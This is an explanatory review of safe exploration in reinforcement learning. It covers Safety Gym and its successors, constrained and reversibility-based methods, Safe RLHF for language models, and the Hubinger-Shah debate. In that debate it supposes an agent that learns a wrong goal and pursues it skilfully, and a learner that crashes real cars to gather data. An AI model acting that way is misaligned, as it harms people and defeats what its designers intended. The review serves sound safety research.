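"Hazards" are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but shouldn't. Vases are light blocks that stand for fragile objects, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are objects that keep moving. The fifth danger is any button other than the lit one. This danger is unusual because the button to avoid now may be the one to press next.

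The cost is 1 for each step in which the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so touching two vases at once adds the same cost as touching one.

Safety Gym rearranges the arena at random before every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path and has to learn to recognise hazards from its sensor readings. Ray and colleagues were concerned that agents could do well on earlier benchmarks, including Atari games, with little or no ability to generalise. But the random layouts contain the same kinds of object in training and evaluation, so they don't test how an agent reacts to kinds of hazard that were absent from training.

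Ray and colleagues set the scale of each robot's actions in Safety Gym partly by hand, and they caution that this could affect some methods, such as the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. That layer picks the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposed, and which action is nearest depends on the scale.

### How the benchmark scores an algorithm

Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of danger, but the experiments combine these costs into one constraint. The limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode, so the robot may act unsafely up to 2.5% of the time. Ray and colleagues let users of the benchmark choose their own limit, but many later papers have kept 25.

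Ray and colleagues measure the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate over the whole of training. The cost rate was contentious. Ray and colleagues counted all costs, arguing that equal total costs usually mean equal risk, whether or not they fall within a budget. Müller and colleagues later added up only the costs above the budget. Dividing by the number of steps also allows comparison of runs of different lengths, although a bad start may barely affect the average over a very long run. Ray and colleagues conceded that the cost rate can also hide wild swings.

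The benchmark compares algorithms across environments by dividing each result by that of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular RL algorithm that, like TRPO, keeps each policy change small. PPO ignores costs, so its reward is roughly what an agent can earn without regard for safety. Violation counts only the cost above the limit of 25. If PPO has a cost of 125 in some environment and another algorithm has a cost of 45, they exceed the limit by 100 and 20, so the second algorithm's violation is 20%.

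Any agent that breaks the constraint ranks below every agent that meets it. Among those that meet it, one agent beats another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. The first rule is severe enough to rank a useless robot above a capable one. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) points out that in the tasks of Safety Gym's successor, a robot starts each episode in a safe place and could avoid all cost by staying there. That robot would rank above one that did the task very well but broke the constraint with a cost of 30.

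### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. The table gives the averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, as a percentage of PPO's.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
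| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the budget but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO retained most of the return, but most of the violation also remained. In an environment where PPO has a cost of 125, these averages would correspond to costs of about 84 for CPO and 28 for PPO-Lagrangian.

This reversed the 2017 finding that CPO kept to its limits better than the Lagrangian method, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. Joshua Achiam was the first author of the 2017 paper and one of two equal first authors of the 2019 one, so the criticism did not come from a rival group. The researchers attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than the old ones. They ran each experiment with only three random seeds (separate training runs from different random starting points).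 They also tuned the settings by hand and warned that better tuning might improve any of the algorithms. An average gap of 59% to 2% over 18 environments is too large to be luck, but it could depend on how they implemented CPO.

Results also differed widely between robots, which the averages don't show. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's return with Point and nearly met the budget, but it kept 5% with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian's Doggo kept none of the return, so it did no better than a robot that stood still, and it was less safe than one because it still incurred costs during training, at 22% of PPO's rate. Doggo learned to walk and earned high returns without constraints, so the difficulty was learning to walk and avoid obstacles at once. CPO's Doggo kept 55% of the return but exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO's did, so the constraint had no useful effect.

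Density mattered as well. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of the return at level 1 and 13% at level 2.

### What it means to pass

OpenAI expected that developers would one day measure a system's safety as they now measure its accuracy, and suggested that governments might use such measures to set standards. It therefore matters how much unsafe behavior a passing score allows.

A training run is on target if its cost rate is 25 per 1,000 steps, or 0.025. The Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, so a run on target contains 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so a run on target contains 2.5 million unsafe steps.

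Safety Gym counts unsafe steps rather than accidents, so a robot that takes 25 steps to cross one hazard uses up its budget for the episode, as does a robot that knocks into 25 vases for one step each. Unsafe steps do no harm in a simulator, and a generous budget is useful for comparing algorithms, because with a budget of zero they might all keep the robot still. But this budget is far from the zero catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues aimed for. An algorithm can stay within it and still be unfit to learn anywhere that a single unsafe step could kill somebody.

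The score also covers only what the designer chose to count. The level 1 Goal environments contain a vase, which represents something fragile at level 2, but the robot can hit it in every episode and still get a perfect safety score. The same is true of the pillar in the level 1 Push environments.

Ray and colleagues identified a reason why better tuning might not be enough. The algorithms they tested are model-free, so they don't learn to predict what their actions will do, and they discard each batch of experience after using it. Such an agent "must continually experience unsafe events" to learn about them. Lipton and colleagues had described the same problem. Ray and colleagues therefore considered agents with a memory of past experience or a model of their environment particularly promising.

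### A fine that reacts sooner

The first notable improvement kept the model-free approach but changed the rule for adjusting the fine. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that the ordinary Lagrangian method overshot the budget or oscillated around it in most Safety Gym environments. They explained this with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with devices such as thermostats.

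The ordinary penalty is proportional to the accumulated excess cost, a method engineers call integral control, and it reacts late. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and the cost has been steady at 25 before it rises to 65 and falls back over five updates.

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | 25 | 45 | 65 | 45 | 25 |
| Accumulated overspend | 0 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
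| Current overspend | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Latest increase in cost | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The accumulated overspend is at its highest when the cost is already back at 25. The fine then goes on pushing the cost down, which produces the same kind of cycle as in the route example. Stooke and colleagues set the fine to

λ = K_P × (current overspend) + K_I × (accumulated overspend) + K_D × (latest increase in cost),

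with a minimum of zero. The K's are constants that the designer chooses. The first term raises the fine as soon as the cost goes over budget and removes that part of it as soon as the cost comes back. The last term reacts to any rise in cost, even one that is still within the budget, so it can slow the agent down before it breaks the limit. Engineers call the combination PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative.

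Stooke and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, making the ordinary fine change faster. This removed the oscillations, but the fine then swung between extremes from one update to the next, and the agent earned lower returns. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping returns high, and it worked over a wide range of settings in all four environments where they compared settings. They called the result a new state of the art for Safety Gym.

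Their Doggo experiments used cost budgets between 50 and 200, looser than the benchmark's 25. A budget of 200 allows the robot to spend a fifth of every episode doing something unsafe. They also scored safety during training by adding up only the costs above the budget, the kind of measure that Achiam and two colleagues had argued against a year earlier.

Other groups have had mixed results with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. The paper's own method adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. In a task where a car drives to a goal, the costs during training were as follows.

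| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with a CVaR limit | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID method had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, but its extreme episodes were worse, which none of Safety Gym's three measures would show. Sauté nearly eliminated cost here with a small loss of reward, but it has performed much worse in later tests.

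### Safety-Gymnasium and a second look at CPO

Safety Gym depended on software that its developers stopped supporting after 2021, and it became hard to install. Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). They kept the three robots and added a racing car and a four-legged "ant". They also added more realistic camera views, tasks for several agents, and tasks in which a running robot has to stay below a speed limit. They released the benchmark with a library of 16 algorithms, including new implementations of the ones from 2019.

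With these, readers can check how much the 2019 result depended on OpenAI's code. The table shows the average cost divided by the budget of 25, so any value above 1 violates the constraint.

| Level 1 task | CPO, OpenAI's code | CPO, new code | PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI's code | PPO-Lagrangian, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Button | 3.65 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Car, Goal | 2.49 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
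| Point, Button | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Point, Goal | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.50 |

CPO's costs are much lower with the new code, though still over the cost limit. CPO keeps most of its reward in the Goal tasks but loses most of it in the Button tasks. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in all four tasks with OpenAI's code but exceeds it in both Point tasks with the new code, and its cost in Point Goal is now higher than CPO's.

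Ji and colleagues also ran a wider comparison on 20 navigation tasks at level 1. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget in 14 of them, its PID version in 9, and TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO in 8 each. By this count, at least, TRPO-Lagrangian no longer has the advantage over CPO that it had in 2019. The 2019 paper was right that CPO doesn't reliably enforce its limit on these tasks, but its conclusion that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably" do so now looks too optimistic. CPO did meet the budget on all six speed-limit tasks, which involve much less chance.

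Results were somewhat better for the Doggo robot. In the Push task, CPO earned 46% of PPO's reward with zero cost, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 53% while staying within the cost budget. In the Button task, no algorithm that met the budget earned more than 2% of PPO's reward.

### Agents that learn a model first

Huang and colleagues took up the suggestion of giving the agent a model of its environment. Their agent, SafeDreamer, learns a world model from stored experience that it reuses. The model predicts future observations, rewards and costs. One version of the agent plans at every step. It samples many sequences of actions, runs them through the world model and discards those with a predicted cost over the budget. It favours the remaining sequences with the highest predicted reward, and after several rounds of sampling it takes the first action of the resulting plan. If too few sequences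 look safe, it favours the ones with the lowest predicted cost. Another version acts without planning, using a policy trained with a Lagrangian penalty on imagined sequences of 15 steps inside the world model.

On five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images as input, the version trained on imagined sequences earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based agent, with 94.3% less cost. Its final policies had almost no cost, which the researchers believe no algorithm had achieved before from images alone. It needed only 2 million training steps. Even at the target cost rate, a run of that length would contain 50,000 unsafe steps instead of 250,000.

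This is the strongest evidence that Ray and colleagues were right about models, but it applies mainly to the finished policy. Although Huang and colleagues describe the agent as behaving safely from the start of training, they acknowledge that it incurs "substantial costs" while learning each task, because it starts each one with an untrained world model. They suggest first training the model on existing data from other tasks.

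### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work has dropped the budget of 25. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to zero on level 2 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and reports the probability that a policy completes an episode safely. This is much closer to what most people would mean by safe. The tasks are still so hard that a method was eligible for best reward in the comparison if at least half of its episodes were safe.

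The simulation-based filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* has the best result for safety during training, with no violations on two tasks, both from Safety-Gymnasium. The paper also proves that the agent can eventually perform as well as one trained directly under hard constraints. The filter needs a reliable way to simulate what will happen, which a robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't have.

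Other researchers avoid new accidents by training agents on existing data instead of through further trial and error. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses recorded episodes from Safety-Gymnasium and two other simulators. The recordings include both safe and unsafe episodes, so collecting them involved unsafe behavior.

OpenAI had also hoped that researchers would combine constraints with safety requirements learned from people. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the agent doesn't receive the cost function and has to infer from demonstrations what to avoid. On three of the four tasks, the paper's method reduced cost by 76% to 92% compared with an agent that ignored safety. The remaining costs were 29 to 70 per episode, still above the usual budget.

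The broadest recent comparison is by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and can train agents up to 200 times faster than Safety-Gymnasium. It has eight tasks at three levels, some from Safety-Gymnasium and some new, such as walking under a low ceiling. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, fifty times as many as Point and Car had in 2019, again with a budget of 25. Across the 24 combinations of task and level, the results for PPO and four of the seven safe RL methods were:

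| Method | Met the budget | Highest reward within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| FOCOPS, a trust-region method | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled fine | 79% | 1 of 24 |
| P3O, with a penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 of 24 |
| PPO without constraints | 12% | 2 of 24 |

A version of Sauté met the budget in only 25% of cases. No method was best overall. PPO-Lagrangian was the safest, but staying safe lowered its rewards, as in 2019. When Tomilin and colleagues changed its budget, lowering it to 15 reduced the reward more than raising it to 35 increased it. None of the methods they tried learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks when given camera images instead of the usual sensor readings. They did not test model-based agents such as SafeDreamer.

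Their speed made it possible to measure how much such comparisons depend on luck and tuning. The margin of error on a final score averaged about 40% of the score with three seeds and 22% with five. Changing one PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian in Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Most papers in this field have reported rankings from a few runs of hand-tuned algorithms, and such rankings deserve little confidence unless the gaps are very large.

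Tomilin and colleagues also tracked how far four of the methods went over budget during training on the easiest level. PID control exceeded the budget by less than the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task where either went over, as Stooke and colleagues had intended. P3O, which learned quickly, exceeded it by the most on seven of the eight tasks. In the task where a humanoid has to run below a speed limit, all four methods met the budget by the end of training, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout, and it barely learned to run. P3O's average excess on that task was larger than the entire budget. On the Push and Circle tasks, every method went noticeably over budget during training, because the agent had to find out which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it.

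## The dispute over whether constraints capture safe exploration

Every score on Safety Gym depends on defining safety as staying within a cost budget. Ray and colleagues knew this definition had alternatives and critics, and they responded to some of them in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The argument continued online within weeks of the release.

### Safety as the ability to go back

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety uses ergodicity instead of a list of hazards, and their simulated Mars rover avoided craters by making sure it could return. An environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". R-MAX and similar methods guarantee efficient exploration only in ergodic environments, and an environment where a helicopter can crash is not ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require that, if the agent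 is recalled at a random moment, some return policy would bring it back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability δ. Exploration that meets this requirement is δ-safe.

The return policy has to work given what the agent knows. Suppose a cave has two exits, one leading home and the other into a trap, and the agent can't tell which is which. A way home exists, but entering the cave is unsafe because the agent would have to guess. Labeling individual states or actions as safe isn't enough either, since the same first step can begin a safe trip or a fatal one.

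Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel substitute a stricter condition that can be enforced efficiently. Their algorithm first calculates a cautious estimate of the chance of getting home from each state. It then looks for the most informative exploration that keeps the average of this estimate above δ. This second step is a constrained MDP in which the chance of being stranded is the cost and 1 − δ is the budget. Reversibility and constraints are therefore less opposed than the later dispute suggests.

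The results on the patch of Mars depended heavily on δ. The middle column gives the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

A rover allowed a 30% risk of being stranded learned nearly five times as much as one allowed a 2% risk, and requiring certainty that the rover would not be stranded made safe exploration impossible.

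Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, brought the idea to deep RL, where the agent has no model to plan with. Their agent learns two policies. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to restore the starting situation. In the process the agent learns a value, Q_reset(s, a), which estimates how well a reset would go after action a in state s. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, this value is the probability of success. An action by the forward policy goes ahead only if

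Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

Otherwise the system cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. Most of the experiments used 20 networks to estimate the value, because a single network can be badly wrong about unfamiliar states. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the agent requests a hard reset, which in the real world requires a person to intervene.

In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that could knock a puck out of its own reach eventually did as well as an ordinary agent, with half as many hard resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned more reward, because it spent less time at the bottom of the cliff.

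Like intrinsic fear, the method still has to learn from accidents, as Eysenbach and colleagues concede.

### Good actions that nobody can undo

Ray and colleagues called this whole approach flawed. They accepted reversibility as a good rule of thumb for some robots but considered it irrelevant in many more cases, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. They credit the point to Pecka and Svoboda's *Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning* (2014). For example, requiring reversibility would stop a surgical robot from removing an appendix and a robot cook from frying an egg.

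In one *Leave no Trace* experiment, a grid had two equally rewarding goals, and the agent could never leave one of them after reaching it. The reset policy kept the agent away from that goal. This did no harm because the other goal was available, and Eysenbach and colleagues assume that every task has at least one ending the agent can undo. If finishing a task is irreversible, their agent would stop just short of finishing.

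The criterion can also permit too much. In the Mars simulation, a state was only a 20-metre square of ground, so getting home meant only that the rover was back where it started. A rover that crushed another team's instrument on the way would still have counted as safe.

So the objection shows that reversibility is not a complete definition of safety. It doesn't show that permanent harm should be treated like any other harm, as it is in Safety Gym. There, touching a vase carries no greater penalty than driving through a circle on the floor, although a real vase might stay broken. None of the benchmark's three measures corresponds to the hard resets that Eysenbach and colleagues counted.

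A designer can still account for permanence by giving permanent damage a higher cost or a separate budget. Eysenbach and colleagues suggested something similar, a cost for each type of hard reset, because their method treated all hard resets as equally bad even though breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. But then someone has to work out beforehand which kinds of damage are permanent, whereas the reset policy learned this without a list.

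Reversibility seems to be the main thing lost when safe exploration was framed as constrained reinforcement learning. It protects against mistakes in the cost function, including harms that are missing from it. People can repair the damage from a reversible accident, correct the cost function and retrain the agent, but correcting the cost function after an irreversible accident does not undo the damage.

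Researchers could combine safety constraints with ergodicity, the requirement that an agent can always get back to where it was. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover takes only steps known to satisfy a safety constraint and makes sure it can get back. *A Survey on Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) defines its subject as learning under safety constraints or ergodicity, and notes that some algorithms apply both.

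### Whether a cost function only moves the problem

A more general criticism concerns alignment, the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends. RL agents often go wrong because a designer wrote a reward function that looked right but wasn't, and constrained RL requires the designer to write a cost function as well. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the agent may be unsafe if the cost function is wrong, so constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

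Supporters of constraints replied that researchers were already training reward functions on human judgements instead of writing them by hand, and that the same techniques could produce cost functions. This answers the worry about hand-written rules, though a learned cost function can be wrong too.

They also conjectured that separating "do"s from "don't"s would make safety requirements easier to learn and transfer between tasks, and more robust. A reward for assembling widgets may be of very little help in learning to assemble doodads, but a cost for hitting a human applies whatever the robot is building. They offered no experiment to support this, and their benchmark runs combined every kind of danger into a single cost.

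Such rules have exceptions that depend on the task. For example, a robot may need to slap a choking person on the back. Eysenbach and colleagues had already made this point with a robot that should avoid hitting itself except when clapping.

### Language models with separate rewards and costs

The best test of the reply came from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and RL then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harm. If somebody asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

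Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The safety labels and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, whose scores are positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. The researchers then trained the language model on both by the Lagrangian method.

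After three rounds, people judged 2.45% of the model's answers to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.08%, and also found the answers more helpful. The improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because from the second round researchers also wrote prompts by hand to draw out harmful answers and added the successful ones to the model's training.

Other results better isolate the effect of separating helpfulness from safety. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% of single overall preferences. Ordinary RLHF on answers from the same first round made the model much more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones sacrificed one aim for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable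 penalty in GPT-4 evaluations. These results are good evidence for Ray and colleagues' claim that people can more easily teach a machine what to avoid if they teach it separately from what to do.

The critics' point still applies to the cost model. A version trained on data from all three rounds misclassified the safety of about one answer in seven. Dai and colleagues had also wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but found this too hard to guarantee and limited the average instead. Since safe answers have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones in the average. If nine answers each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero.

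This is also not really a test of safe exploration, because a chatbot in training can produce thousands of dangerous answers without hurting anyone, as long as only annotators and other models read them.

Later work has mostly strengthened the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then tests it on held-out prompts. If an upper estimate of the model's average cost is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The paper proves that the probability of an unsafe model passing is no higher than a level the user chooses, and tests the method on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. But a model counts as unsafe only if its average score from the cost model is above the limit, so a harmful model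 can pass with high confidence if the cost model scores some kind of harm too low.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) criticize the reliance on average cost in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They sort the costs of the trained model's answers from lowest to highest, do the same for a reference model, and compare the two at every rank. Ideally the trained model would be no worse at any rank, including among the worst answers, but the algorithm enforces a weaker condition. It adds up the improvements at the ranks where the trained model is better and ignores the ranks where it is worse. A model could therefore in principle meet the condition even if its worst answers were worse than the reference model's, unless the designer gives those ranks more weight. In the experiments, their models were about as helpful as those from Safe RLHF and less harmful, including on a separate set of harmful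 requests.

Safe RLHF has nevertheless held up well. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found that Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, ahead even of the paper's own method, which needs less compute. The two kinds of judge used in the comparison differed in how far they separated "do"s from "don't"s. GPT-4o-mini's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, which suggests that they mostly reflected general quality. The correlation was only 0.13 for scores from reward and cost models trained on separate human labels.

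The same scheme has spread to other systems. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that handle images as well as text. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds an adjustable penalty for each constraint to a training method that scores each attempt against others at the same prompt. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses this approach for models that control robots. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tests it on clinical agents and also removes inadmissible actions from the agent's options, combining a budget with something like a Blocker. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead returns to a fixed penalty.

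The conjecture about transfer has had a weaker test. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its costs from a model that the Safe RLHF team published, which shows that a cost model can at least be reused beyond the language model it was made for. But the cost model is still used to judge a chatbot's answers, which is much less demanding than transferring the constraint "do not strike a human" from a factory to a hospital. Any errors in a cost model also carry over to every project that reuses it.

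### What counts as an accident

AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah disagreed about what safe exploration means. Their exchange ran from late 2019 into early 2020, and Alex Ray, who co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, joined in.

Hubinger began by contrasting agents that explore at random with agents that learn how to explore. An epsilon-greedy agent sometimes acts at random, so if its policy is otherwise safe, engineers mainly have to make sure that random actions are safe on average. An agent that has learned to explore does so to pursue whatever goal it has learned. Suppose training in small mazes has taught it to look for a green arrow, when its designers wanted it to reach the end of the maze. In a larger maze with the arrow away from the end, it will search skilfully for the arrow rather than try both places to find out which one the designers meant. Better exploration therefore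 makes this agent more capable without correcting its goal.

Shah objected that this mixed up two kinds of exploration. Within an episode, the policy itself gathers information, as OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota did when it went to check a monster's health. Across episodes, an algorithm designed by people, such as epsilon-greedy, makes the agent try things so that later episodes will go better. Shah said that safe exploration in machine learning usually means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. He thought Hubinger's worry about goals was almost unrelated to this and needed another name.

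Hubinger then asked by whose standard a failure counts as an accident. An engineer would call any unintended failure an accident, but that definition covers most of AI safety. If an accident is whatever the training signal scores badly, then every failure to generalise is one. If it is something the agent itself did not intend, then an agent that avoids accidents is just better at achieving its own goals, which is a matter of capability, not safety.

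Hubinger proposed defining safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes. OpenAI's announcement had given the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. An ordinary agent already has a reason to be careful within an episode, because a crash lowers its reward. But its designers have to add an incentive to explore for the sake of later episodes, and this incentive may lead the agent to crash a real car to get more data about crashes.

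Shah defended the engineer's point of view as suited to a car that has to learn without a single collision, but agreed that it would not make sense for very powerful systems. Human intervention and shielding both work by using what the engineer knows and the agent doesn't. Shah asked for a case that would count as better exploration across episodes but not as preventing an accidental mistake, or the other way round. Hubinger gave none, saying that "accidental mistake" was too unclear to build an example on.

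The claim that avoiding mistakes is merely a matter of capability is about half right. Ray, who largely agreed with Hubinger, mentioned a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. An agent that needs fewer collisions is both more capable and safer, and Ray thought that for the moment faster learning was probably safer learning too. But Ray expected that designers might eventually have to accept slower learning of other things so that an agent could learn about safety faster. Capability and safety also differ in Hubinger's own example, in which a very capable learner might crash a few cars early on because the data is worth it, and end up an excellent driver. Those crashes would show up in Safety Gym's cost rate but not in the learner's final reward.

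### Whether a constraint is just another objective

Hubinger regarded constraints as part of the objective, "only specified slightly differently". On this view, constrained RL is mostly a way to write a better reward, and it counts as safe exploration only as far as it limits what the agent tries across episodes. Shah similarly said that Safety Gym made two separate proposals, one to state objectives as rewards plus constraints and another to count violations throughout training.

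For an ordinary constrained MDP, Hubinger's description is not quite accurate, because no fixed penalty makes the delivery vehicle from the route example take the fast route exactly one time in seven. For language models it is. Their training normally includes a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for drifting away from the original model. With this penalty there is exactly one best policy for each fine λ, and its cost changes smoothly as the fine rises. Chittepu and colleagues use this to reduce the constrained problem to maximising

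r − λ*c,

where r is the reward, c the cost and λ* a single fixed number, with the same KL penalty as before.

The delivery vehicle shows what changes. Suppose it starts out choosing each route half the time and pays a KL penalty, with a weight of 1, for moving away from that. With a fine of λ, it then takes the fast route with probability

1 / (1 + e^(0.35λ − 4)).

A fixed fine of about 16.5 gives exactly one trip in seven, which is what the budget of 0.1 allows.

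The constraint becomes an ordinary reward only once λ* is known, and λ* depends on how the model behaves. Chittepu and colleagues had to estimate it from sample answers and got 0.6 for their Llama model. The designer still specifies a limit rather than a penalty weight, which was Ray and colleagues' original argument for constraints. The equivalence also applies only to the finished policy and doesn't cover harm during training, which is the subject of the second proposal that Shah described.

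Ray doubted that the boundaries between episodes would last, since people learn without them, and expected the two kinds of exploration to merge once they disappeared. Hubinger conceded that he had drawn the distinction too sharply, but thought one difference would remain between exploration that training rewards and exploration that it does not. Another participant suggested treating all the episodes as one long decision problem and measuring regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. If a catastrophe would add more regret than everything else combined, an agent with low regret has to be safe.

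If Ray is right about episodes, the argument over reversibility also changes. Safety Gym resets the vases and returns the robot to a starting point after 1,000 steps. An agent that learns continuously in somebody's house has no such reset, so whether it can undo its actions matters even if nobody assigned them a cost.

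## Catastrophes that nobody has specified

Suppose a robot learns to make coffee in people's kitchens, and its designers have given it a cost function and a budget. It could still do permanent damage in several ways.

The cost function may omit the harm. If the designers thought of collisions and spills but forgot about gas, leaving the stove on incurs no cost, so the robot can do it every day and stay within budget. The vase in Safety Gym that has no cost attached is a small example.

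The cost function may include a harm that the robot has never caused. The designers can set the cost of a fire at a million, but the robot can't learn from that number which actions start fires. Until there is a fire, the recorded cost of fires is zero, so a Lagrangian method doesn't adjust the robot's behavior to prevent them.

A robot may also meet a situation unlike any in training. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a coffee robot trained on counters that held only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on the counter. The training data are equally consistent with breaking it being good, bad or neutral.

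Of these harms, a cost budget addresses only the fire, and only after the first one has given the algorithm a cost to reduce. It does nothing about the gas. It covers the vase only if the designers thought of vases and the robot can tell that it is about to damage one.

### Two doors that look alike

An agent stands in a room with two closed doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door kills the agent. In the other world, the outcomes are swapped. Until the agent opens a door, it observes the same things in both worlds, so it has to behave the same way in both.

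An agent that tries both doors dies in either world. If it opens only one, choosing the left door with probability p, its chance of dying is 1 − p in the first world, where the right door is fatal, and p in the second, where the left door is. In at least one of the worlds, that chance is 1/2 or more. With ten such rooms in a row, an agent that tosses a coin in each room survives about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that never opens a door is safe but gets no reward. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the agent has no information about which door is fatal until it opens one.

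A cost function doesn't help either. It can assign a cost of 1 to dying, and a budget of 0.1 then rules out choosing a door at random, but the agent still can't tell which door is fatal. In a simulator, the agent can die once, start again and take the other door, which is how most of the algorithms in this field learn.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and reviews how learning theory gets around it. The most common way is to assume that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because somebody resets it periodically. A less obvious way is to judge the agent only on how well it does from its current state, so that an agent in Hell counts as successful because all its actions there are equally bad.

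Neither helps if the harm is permanent. The agent then needs information that doesn't come from its own real-world trials. It could start with prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe, make the fatal mistake in a simulation, or get help from somebody who knows about the doors.

### Whether avoidance carries over to new environments

Simulation helps only if what the agent learns there still works in environments it has not seen. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues let agents die as often as necessary in a limited number of training environments. Each agent then had one attempt at each new environment, with no further learning. The new environments contained the same dangers in different places.

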